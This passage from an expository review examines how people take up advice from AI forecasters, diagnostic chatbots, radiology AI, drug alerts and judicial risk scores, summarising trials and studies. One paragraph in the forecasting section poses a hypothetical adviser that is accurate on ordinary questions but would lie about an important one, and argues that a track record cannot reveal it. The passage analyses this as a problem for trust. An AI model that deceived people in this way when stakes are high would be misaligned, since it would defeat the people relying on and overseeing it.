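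Sixty percent of the interviewees supported requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts in their reports and explain any disagreement with them. Analysts could still reject a forecast, but they would have to notice it. Opponents expected analysts to treat the rule as a formality.

### AI forecasters

AI has since made good probabilities much easier to get. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests that pit a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where 0 means that the two did equally well:

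| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as last summer's about 94% of the time. Contests like this can detect only large differences, because the professionals answer only about a hundred questions a season (99 in spring 2026). The best individual forecasters are still human, with professionals taking the top four places in the summer ranking of individual bots and people. The choice of bots also matters, since a team of all 274 scored −12.1.

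Other contests show the same change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the best AI systems were probably level with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 bots held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. AI systems held the top two places when the Cup ended in September.

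A track record can go out of date before anyone can complete it. In 2025, de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, which was probably true. Anyone who used that season's scores to decide whether to listen to an AI in 2026 would have turned down advice about as good as a professional's. People could also make the opposite mistake and trust an AI too much, if a company replaces a model that has earned a good record with one that has none.

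Near-parity has made good forecasts cheaper. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while prediction markets cover only a small sample of questions. There is less evidence that near-parity has changed what officials do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* urges US intelligence to adopt crowd forecasting, but that is not evidence of use. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lets readers compare probabilities from three AI forecasting companies with those of experts and the Metaculus community, but it does not show that anyone acts on the AI forecasts. It also publishes the AI systems' reasoning, which readers would not need if a good record were enough for them. Better accuracy addresses only one of the obstacles that Samotin and colleagues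 found, doubts about accuracy, and only once officials hear of it.

People do use AI forecasts when they have an assistant. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues gave 991 people six forecasting questions and a language model to consult. One version followed the practices of superforecasters. Another was designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events have happened). A control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts. Both assistants improved accuracy by roughly a quarter compared with the control group. The superforecasting assistant did better than the overconfident one only when the researchers left out one unusual question.

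This is encouraging about whether people will use an assistant's advice, but less so about whether they can tell good advice from bad, since they gained almost as much from an assistant with bad forecasting habits as from one with good habits. The flawed assistant may still have supplied useful facts, and participants answered too few questions to learn from experience which kind of assistant they had.

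### What a record leaves out

Most forecasting contests test predictions of what will happen, but people who want advice usually need to know what will happen if they do one thing instead of another. Alexander lists such conditional questions among those where nobody yet knows how well AI forecasters' success will hold up. They are also harder to score. Suppose a surgeon says that a patient's appendix has a 60% chance of bursting without an operation, and that the operation has a 1% chance of serious complications. If every patient accepts the operation, the surgeon soon has a long record on complications but none on burst appendixes, so nobody can score the 60% estimate that justified operating. Results from patients who refuse help only if those patients were as ill as the ones who accepted. Assigning patients to treatment at random would solve this, but randomized trials are not possible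 for decisions such as whether to go to war.

A good score may also reflect someone else's judgment. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current prediction-market price on some of its questions. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than that price, and none demonstrably beat it. An adviser who repeated the market's price would have an excellent record on these questions but no forecast to give on a question without a market.

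Finally, a record of ordinary forecasts cannot reveal an adviser who is honest about small matters but would lie about a large one. Suppose a recipient thinks there is a 10% chance that her adviser is like this, and that such an adviser is right about ordinary questions exactly as often as an honest one. After 290 good forecasts, or even 29,000, she should still think the chance is 10%, because both kinds of adviser would produce the same record. Her estimate can improve only if she asks questions that the adviser believes are important, or keeps the adviser from knowing which questions are important.

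## How good advice gets lost in medicine

Doctors seldom find out what would have happened to a patient under different advice, so they can rarely build a track record as forecasters do. Researchers therefore use cases with known answers. They give the same cases to an AI system and to people who can consult it, and compare the scores. In several of these trials the AI did much better alone than people did with its help, so some of its good advice was not reaching people's final answers.

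Good advice can get lost at any of four steps. The patient has to seek the advice, which includes giving the adviser the relevant facts, and then understand it, believe it and act on it. If nine in ten pieces of good advice survive each step, only about two thirds survive all four. The remedy depends on the step, since making advice more convincing doesn't help a patient who forgot to mention an important symptom.

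### Two trials with the same cases

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All of the doctors could use their usual reference works, and half could also use GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

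The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated benefit was 2 percentage points, but the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 4 to a gain of 8. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

All 22 doctors whose transcripts survived had consulted GPT-4. But when GPT-4 worked alone, it received the whole case and instructions that the researchers had refined over several attempts. The doctors wrote their own prompts, and 9 of the 25 with access to GPT-4 had used a language model once at most. Their prompts may have drawn out worse answers, or they may have received the right answer and dismissed it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial did not measure which of these happened.

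Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), set out to improve on this result. They used the same cases and scoring scheme with 70 doctors, and wrote instructions that turned GPT-4 into a more structured adviser without retraining it. They randomly assigned the doctors to one of two procedures:

- **AI first:** The doctor pasted the case into the system and read the AI's suggestions (five possible diagnoses and seven next steps) before answering.
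- **AI second:** The doctor answered with the usual reference works, then pasted in both the case and the answers. The AI gave its own analysis, followed by a synthesis that showed where the two agreed and disagreed and criticized each diagnosis. The doctor then kept or changed the original answers.

| | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4 (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
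| Structured system, AI first (means) | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Structured system, AI second (means) | 75% | 82% | 87% |

The AI's own score is 90% in the later paper's abstract but 87% in its results section. The 90% is probably a rounded median, since the discussion section gives a median of 89.5%, and the 87% is probably a mean. The mean is fairer to compare with the doctors' scores, which are also means. It may be slightly too low, because the AI did not rank its seven next steps and the graders counted only the first three.

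Doctors with the ordinary chatbot closed about a ninth of the gap between their unaided score and the AI's. With the structured system, doctors closed more than half of the gap when the AI went second and about five sixths when it went first. The AI alone scored about the same in both trials, and so did the doctors alone, so better advice does not explain the improvement. This suggests that how doctors received the advice made a difference.

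The synthesis may explain the result, since it showed doctors each disagreement and prompted them to decide. But the AI-first group could skip the synthesis and did at least as well. A simpler explanation is that every doctor had to paste in the full case, so the AI always had the facts it needed and always gave a complete answer. The trial by Everett and colleagues had no group using an ordinary chatbot, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

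There are other reasons to be cautious in comparing the trials. The later one took place a year after the first, and 39% of its doctors already used generative AI every week, compared with 16% in the earlier trial. A member of the research team also showed them how to enter a case. The 75% baseline comes from the AI-second group's first answers. When those doctors answered again, they had a second look at the case as well as the AI's opinion, and no group took a second look without AI for comparison. Judging by the margins of error in the two papers, chance could also easily explain the difference between a gain of 2 points and the AI-second group's gain of 6.8. The AI-first group's gain of 9.9 differs from the 2-point gain by just about enough to be significant at the 5% level.

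The before-and-after comparison within the AI-second group is more reliable, and it gives some idea of how well doctors chose what to accept. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, scores rose in 52 cases after the doctor saw the AI's opinion, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Eleven of the 12 falls were by one point out of four.

When the AI went second, however, it tended to repeat the doctor's answers, even though it had been instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them first, and 3% of the time when it had not. A doctor who then sees the AI agree may become more confident without having learned anything. This may be why the AI-first group scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, although the two groups' overall scores did not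 differ significantly.

### What patients leave out

Most members of the public, unlike doctors, don't know which facts are likely to matter when they describe a medical case to a chatbot. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical situations, such as having a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups could each consult a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website.

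Given the full description, the models alone named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group did better, with odds of naming a relevant condition about 1.8 times as high. The transcripts show where the advice disappeared:

| Stage | A relevant condition appeared |
|---|---|
| Model given the full description | 95% |
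| Model in conversation with a participant (average of the three models) | 69% |
| Participant's final answer | less than 34.5% |

The first drop happened while people were seeking advice. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 opened with a message that left out information the model needed. In 7 of the 16, the participant supplied more later. The models were also sensitive to wording. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar terms, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

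The second drop is larger. About half of the participants whose model had mentioned a relevant condition did not include one in their answer. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were right. Participants listed 1.3, of which 39% were right. Picking at random from the model's suggestions would have produced 34%, so participants could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones. Some of the overall gap may come from the scoring, which favored longer lists because it counted an answer as correct if any condition in it was relevant.

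The loss was smaller on the more practical question of what to do. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while participants using a model chose it less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. Participants did poorly partly because good advice often didn't carry through to their choices, and partly because the advice was mediocre, since even someone who always followed the model would have been wrong in more than four cases out of ten.

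Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people, and they did poorly in different situations than people did. A developer who tested a medical chatbot only on exam questions and simulated patients would miss most of the problem. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge and may ask better questions. But more knowledge alone would not have helped much, because the models already named a relevant condition nearly every time they had the full description.

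### When doctors half believe the AI

An AI that reads X-rays works from the same image as the radiologist, so the radiologist does not have to describe anything to it but still has to decide how far to believe it. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays. Depending on the case, the radiologists saw an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, because most chest diseases have no definitive test.

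The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with a disease and one without, it would give the first a higher probability of having it 85% of the time. The best possible combination of the AI's estimate and a radiologist's would have reached 88%. Seeing the AI's estimates moved the radiologists' own estimates closer to the AI's, reducing the average gap by 18%, but on average the radiologists became no more accurate. They became more accurate when the AI gave a disease a very low probability, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate one. Seeing the AI's estimate also improved the accuracy of radiologists who had been unsure, and reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident, usually correctly, that nothing was wrong.

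Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its estimate as separate evidence although it came from the same X-ray. The two mistakes can occur together. Suppose a patient has a one in five chance of having a disease, or odds of 1 to 4. The X-ray shows a faint shadow that is twice as common in patients with the disease, which raises the odds to 2 to 4, or a probability of 33%. The AI bases its estimate on the same shadow and also reports 33%, so the radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 33%. If she counts the shadow again as separate evidence, she doubles the odds and reaches 50%. If she also gives this supposed new evidence only half weight, she multiplies the odds by √2 instead and reaches 41%, which is still too high.

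Agarwal and colleagues show that a radiologist whose only mistake is giving the AI too little weight still adjusts her judgment in the right direction, but not far enough, so the AI can only improve her decisions. Double counting makes some advice worse than none. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore not solve the problem, and in the example would make it worse.

Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases are best left either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see the AI's estimate. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* that goes further, arguing that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, doctors who try to correct its errors will probably make the results worse. The essay cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical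 studies, in which teams of doctors and AI did not outperform the AI alone, but acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. One of its four authors runs a health AI company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

However, the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. Seeing the clinical history brought their estimates about 4% closer to the specialists' opinion. Agarwal and colleagues find that if radiologists could combine this information correctly with the AI's assessment, it would be best for them to read many more of the cases with the AI's help.

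### When doctors believe the AI too much

In the trials so far, doctors mostly failed to benefit from good advice. Qazi and colleagues looked for the opposite error, following bad advice, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes for six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group received the recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

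Doctors with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with the altered ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the entire loss came from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points per case. The share of cases in which the doctor's preferred diagnosis was right fell from 90.5% to 76.1%. The doctors didn't have to look at the recommendations, but about 70% chose to, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial.

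The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the altered advice left doctors worse off than no advice. An adviser that is seriously wrong in half of all cases is also unusual. But the doctors still missed many of the mistakes, even though they had medical training, a warning about this kind of error and access to other references.

Doctors may not notice such mistakes even when they can see what happens to the patients. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments in which an AI sorted patients with an invented disease by whether they were highly sensitive to a treatment. The sorting was meaningless. In one experiment, the treatment worked moderately well for both groups, but doctors judged it highly effective for the patients the AI had called highly sensitive. In the other, patients recovered just as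 often without the treatment as with it, and doctors made the same mistake. They interpreted the results in light of the AI's advice, so the results did not show them that the advice was bad. They did no better than lay people in an earlier study.

### The same care from a different doctor

Belief also depends on who gives the advice. In *Does Diversity Matter for Health?*, Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2019) offered preventive care to Black men in Oakland, California, and randomly assigned each man a Black or a non-Black male doctor. The men chose services before meeting the doctor and again afterward.

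Before the meeting, the two groups chose about the same number of services. Afterward, the men who had met a Black doctor were much more likely to choose each service, and the difference was largest for invasive services. The researchers estimate that Black doctors could reduce the gap in deaths from heart disease between Black and white men by 19%.

Both groups could choose from the same services, and one group began to accept more than the other only after the men had met their doctors, so what happened in the consultation must have mattered. The doctors may have explained the services differently, or the men may have found it easier to ask questions of one doctor than of another. In either case, many men turned down care that they would have accepted from someone else.

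### What happens if the patient sues

A doctor may believe a recommendation and still hesitate to act on it for fear of a lawsuit. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a study of AI in psychiatry, doctors worried about liability whether or not they followed the AI. One expected the psychiatrist to be blamed if they trusted the AI and a patient died. Others wondered what their liability would be if they disagreed with the AI and turned out to be wrong.

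Legal scholars have mostly worried about the first situation. Courts tend to protect doctors who give standard care, so a doctor who follows an AI's advice to treat a particular patient differently gives up that protection. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested whether jurors would hold this against a doctor by presenting 2,000 American adults with a case in which a patient was harmed. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new American participants and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

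In the case, a woman with ovarian cancer needs chemotherapy. The hospital's AI recommends either the standard dose or a different one, the doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the treatment harms her. Each participant read one of the four versions and rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The average ratings in the later study were:

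| AI recommended | Doctor | American adults | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard dose | Accepted | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for the German doctors' rating of an accepted nonstandard dose, but its other figures imply 6.07.)

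Participants in all three groups rated doctors clearly lower for rejecting a recommendation for the standard dose. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, doctors received similar ratings whether they accepted or rejected it. A doctor who always followed the AI would therefore never get noticeably lower ratings than one who rejected its advice, and would sometimes get higher ones. American participants rated doctors about 0.4 points higher when the AI agreed with them, whichever dose they gave.

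These are opinions about one invented case, not verdicts, and all the averages were on the favorable side of the scale. The test for "similar" was also fairly loose, because it allowed differences of up to half a standard deviation. Still, the results give little support to the idea that liability law must discourage doctors from using AI. If anything, a doctor who wants to avoid blame has a reason to follow the AI even when she suspects it is wrong. Participants rated the decision without knowing whether the AI was generally reliable, so this protection would also cover a doctor who followed a poor system.

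### Warnings that doctors override

Fear of lawsuits does not make doctors obey every computer, however. Hospital software has long warned doctors when they prescribe two drugs that can interact dangerously. The doctor can cancel the prescription or override the warning and continue. Doctors override most of them:

| Setting | Warnings | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Large teaching hospital, "very severe" interactions only | 38,409 | 88% |
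| Saudi hospital | 7,098 | 92% |
| American primary care, with unimportant warnings mostly screened out | 24,849 | 60% |

The figures come, in order, from *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*; *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023); and *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*

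Most of these warnings deserve to be ignored, so doctors who override them are not necessarily showing algorithm aversion. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviewed 382 warnings for drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode, and found that only 7.3% were clinically relevant. A doctor who overrode all 382 without reading them would have been right about 93% of the time. In the teaching hospital, one combination of two blood thinners caused half of the warnings. The software there also raised false alarms because it did not use data about the individual patient, such as heart measurements that show whether a drug is likely to be dangerous.

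Doctors who override a warning may still follow its advice. In the Saudi hospital, the reasons doctors gave most often for an override were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). If they did, they followed the advice in about 60% of the cases that the software recorded as overrides, but nobody appears to have checked.

But doctors who get used to dismissing warnings also dismiss some that matter. The American study examined eight overrides from each of the 62 doctors and other prescribers who overrode warnings most often. Of these overrides, 68% were judged appropriate, but the other 158 put patients at risk of serious problems such as sharp falls in blood pressure and damage to the heart. The share of risky overrides may be lower among prescribers who override warnings less often.

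The teaching hospital also had pharmacists review some of the overrides. They recommended a change in only 3.2% of those they reviewed, and doctors accepted 79% of these recommendations. The doctors may prefer advice from a colleague. But the pharmacists also knew more about each patient and spoke up only when they thought something was wrong, so their advice was far more likely to be worth following. The comparison cannot separate these two explanations, but it does show that doctors who override nearly nine in ten of the software's most serious warnings will often change a prescription when they get more selective advice.

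### Personal advice from a chatbot

People who ask a chatbot about their own lives seem to follow its advice far more readily. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. The chatbot had also made suggestions to the control group, and 59.5% of them said they had followed those.

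The study found no clear relationship between the stakes of the advice and whether participants said they followed it. The researchers used a language model to rate how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming each piece of advice was, and participants reported following high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time. The seriousness of the problem did make a difference, with people most likely to follow advice about moderately serious problems, but 62% of those with the most serious problems also said they had followed it. Giving the chatbot personal information about the participant raised the overall rate of following advice slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%.

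All of these figures are self-reported, and some participants may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The study also did not establish what people would have done without the advice, so some, like the patients who already wanted their operation, may have done what they had planned anyway.

The advice did not make people measurably happier than a chat about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who said they had followed the advice reported larger improvements than those who had not, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. Acting on any suggestion may lift people's mood, or people who are ready to make changes may both follow more advice and feel better. Well-being after a few weeks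 is also an imperfect measure of the advice's quality, since good career advice may take years to help and good health advice may be unpleasant. The study used extra safeguards to block harmful answers, so it cannot show how often people would have followed dangerous advice.

Uptake of advice in medicine can be very low or very high, and neither reliably shows how good the advice is. Doctors override most drug warnings, usually with good reason, but some of the warnings they override are important. Most people say they follow a chatbot's personal advice, and the share who say so does not detectably fall when a mistake would do them more harm. Part of the difference probably comes from the first step, seeking the advice. The chatbot's users were discussing a problem they had chosen, while a drug warning interrupts a doctor who has already decided what to prescribe.

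## How incentives and accountability shape uptake in policy and the courts

Officials often have reasons not to act even on advice they believe, whereas people who ask a chatbot about their own careers can usually act on its advice at once. A mayor who funds a preschool program spends the money now, while any gain in test scores may come after the next election. A judge who releases a defendant because an algorithm recommended it may take the blame if the defendant then attacks someone. A city that has learned how to write a better payment reminder can use that knowledge only if it has a department that sends reminders.

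### How policymakers respond to studies

These problems arise only if the official believes the advice. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as program officers in government agencies, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organizations. Participants estimated how likely a program was to have various effects on school enrollment. They then saw invented results from two studies and answered again.

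How far participants moved toward a study's result gives a weight of advice for that study. Participants also showed how uncertain they were, so Vivalt and Coville could compare this weight with the best weight to give an honest adviser, which is lower for less precise studies.

Participants gave the results about 0.17 more weight when they were better than expected than when they were worse. But the measure was noisy. Only 55% of the weights fell between 0 and 1, and among those the difference shrank to 0.08, which could be chance. Participants also seemed to pay too little attention to how precise the results were, but the evidence for this was even weaker. Vivalt and Coville estimate that someone with both habits who read six studies would expect an effect of 4.5 points when the evidence justified 4.1. That person would also be too certain, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

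Participants did react to uncertainty when they divided a small sum of real money among programs. Those who saw wide margins of error around the results for cash transfers gave that program 8.4 percentage points less of the money and further research 5.7 points more. People also took more account of precision when they saw the number of people in a study than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval.

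Policymakers showed about the same biases as researchers, but they initially expected larger effects and were more certain of them, despite knowing less about the programs. An official who is too certain beforehand will give a new study too little weight, even if she correctly combines its findings with her prior beliefs.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar experiment with 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors. To learn what a study of early-childhood programs had found, officials were willing to give up an average of about $36 worth of tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. Those who learned the result shifted their beliefs toward it, and shifted them further if the study was large, though a quarter did not change their beliefs at all. Hjort and colleagues found little sign that officials favored good news, but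 their data were not precise enough to rule it out.

### From belief to action

In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues followed mayors to see what they did. At a national convention, they invited the mayors of 881 randomly chosen municipalities to a 45-minute session about research on reminder letters, which get more people to pay their taxes. They did not invite the mayors of 937 other municipalities.

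About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the uninvited municipalities were sending such letters. Attending the session raised the likelihood of sending them by 10 percentage points, so it persuaded about 10 of every 68 municipalities that would not otherwise have sent them. Because most invited mayors stayed away, the invitations raised the rate across all invited municipalities by only about 4 points.

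Mayors who could not run again were about as likely to attend the session and adopt the letters as mayors who could, so hope of re-election does not seem to have driven the decision. But the letters are cheap and can bring in money while the mayor is still in office, so they are a poor test of how mayors treat advice whose benefits come later. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that a recommendation without any research behind it might have worked just as well.

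### Cities that ran their own trials

Unlike the mayors, who had to take other people's research on trust, the American cities studied in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) had tested the advice themselves. Between 2015 and 2019, 30 cities ran 73 randomized trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organization that applies psychology to public services. Typically, a department sent some people a redesigned letter or email and measured whether more of them did what it asked, such as paying a bill. On average, the share who did rose by 1.9 percentage points from a base of 15%.

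Starting in 2021, the researchers asked every department whether it had gone on using the new version. The answer was yes after 27% of the trials:

| | Share of trials whose new version the city adopted |
|---|---|
| Estimated effect was negative | 25% |
| Positive but not statistically significant | 25% |
| Positive and significant | 30% |
| Smallest third of effects | 17% |
| Largest third of effects | 38% |
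| City's contact for the trial had left | 19% |
| City's contact still worked there | 33% |
| Message was new | 12% |
| Message changed one the city already sent | 67% |

The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a message. The difference in adoption between the trials with the smallest and largest effects could be due to chance, although 73 trials are too few to rule out a moderate influence. Whether the city already sent a similar message mattered far more. Researchers and specialists predicted that cities would adopt changes to existing messages more often than new messages, by 11 percentage points, but the actual difference was 55 points.

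DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to inertia. A department that already sends a letter every month only has to change the wording, while a department that wrote one for a trial has to find someone to keep sending it. Cities that dropped the new messages sent nothing in their place. The cost of paper and postage does not explain the gap, which was similar for online messages. Differences between cities do not fully explain it either, because it also appeared within the same city.

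City employees said it would help most if their leaders made the change a priority, and they ranked stronger evidence among the least helpful measures. The cities adopted so few of the successful messages that they gained only about a third of the possible improvement. Making the advice easier to check would have helped little, because the cities had already checked it.

### Recommendations as cover

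Judges can follow a recommendation without setting up anything new, but they may have to answer for the result. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. The public may hear about it if a released defendant commits a violent crime, but nobody can know whether a detained defendant would have caused no trouble. Stevenson and Doleac studied sentencing in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), and several judges told them that this difference affects their decisions.

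A recommendation can shift some of that blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) studies a change in Kentucky, where judges already saw an algorithm's estimate of each defendant's risk. In June 2011, they also began to receive a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk. The estimates stayed the same, so judges who cared only about the estimates had no reason to change their decisions.

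The recommendations raised the share of decisions without money bail by 10 to 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants. In cases near the cut-off, such decisions became about 40% more common according to the latest version of Albright's paper, and 50% according to an earlier one. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows the recommendation can share the blame for a bad outcome with the legislature that designed it. This fits the results, but judges can also infer from a recommendation what the legislature wants, and some may have followed it for that reason.

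Virginia introduced a risk score for sex offenders that allowed judges to give longer sentences to those with high scores but did not authorize shorter sentences for anyone. Sentences nevertheless became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges politically, because they could point to it if the offender committed another crime. The mock jurors rated doctors more favorably for following an AI's advice, and judges would have the same incentive to follow a score if the public viewed them similarly.

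Researchers often propose accountability as a remedy for over-reliance. *Computer Says No* (2021) notes that people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly and consider more information. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) considers accountability especially important for elected decision-makers, such as judges.

Accountability to voters in real elections, by contrast, increased uptake without making decisions noticeably better, probably because voters can see when a released defendant gets into trouble but not when a detained defendant would have stayed out of it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges running for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterward. The share of released defendants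 who got into trouble hardly changed.

### Comparing judges with a risk score

Like voters, researchers cannot see what detained defendants would have done if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova and colleagues, 2023) examines whether judges improve on a risk score when they overrule it. The study covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The score estimated the risk of misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended detention in about 16% of cases.

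Judges overruled 18% of the algorithm's recommendations. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. Fear of blame cannot fully explain these decisions, since judges are especially open to blame when they release someone against a recommendation to detain. However, some of the defendants released this way got out by paying bail that the judge had set.

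We can't tell whether overrides improve decisions without knowing what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 commit misconduct. An algorithm that also released 80 might choose 70 of the same people, including 10 of the 12 who committed misconduct, and 10 people the judge detained. Nobody knows how the detained people would have behaved if released, so the algorithm's misconduct rate could be anywhere from 12.5% (10 in 80) to 25% (20 in 80), compared with 15% for the judge.

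Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, because a person's decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. In the real data, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%, depending on whether all, some or none of the detained defendants would have behaved well if released.

Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by using the way the court assigned cases. Among people whom the police arrested at the same time and place, it was close to random which judge a defendant got. The judges therefore saw similar defendants but released different shares of them. The method has three steps:

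1. Take all defendants with risk scores below some cut-off. For each judge, calculate the share released and the share of those released who committed misconduct.
2. Draw a line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100%. If judges who release 80% of these defendants see misconduct in 10% of cases, and judges who release 90% see it in 12%, the line reaches 14% at 100%. That is the estimated rate for the whole group, including people whom some judges detained.
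3. Repeat this for other cut-offs. The results show what misconduct rate the algorithm would have had at each release rate.

The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm:

effect of the judge's discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Using the same release rate separates skill from leniency. A judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is riskiest, but wants to release more people than it recommends, gets a result of zero.

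About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and 10% did better. On average, discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, though the margin of error is wide.

The worse-than-random result rests on a small difference. The defendants whom judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, and the estimated rate if judges had released everyone is 14.7%. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply a rate of about 9% for the defendants they detained. The 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, however, so the detained defendants may have been about as risky as the released ones, but there is no sign that they were riskier.

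The method depends on the line staying straight where there are few judges to confirm it. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the researchers usually did not have to extend the line far. They also tried extending it only as far as the most lenient judge and making the assumptions about the remaining defendants that most favored the judges. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

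### Good reasons to overrule

Officials may have good reasons to overrule advice that is more accurate on average than their own judgment. They may have information that the adviser lacks. For example, the score in this city did not account for mental illness, but the report judges received sometimes mentioned it.

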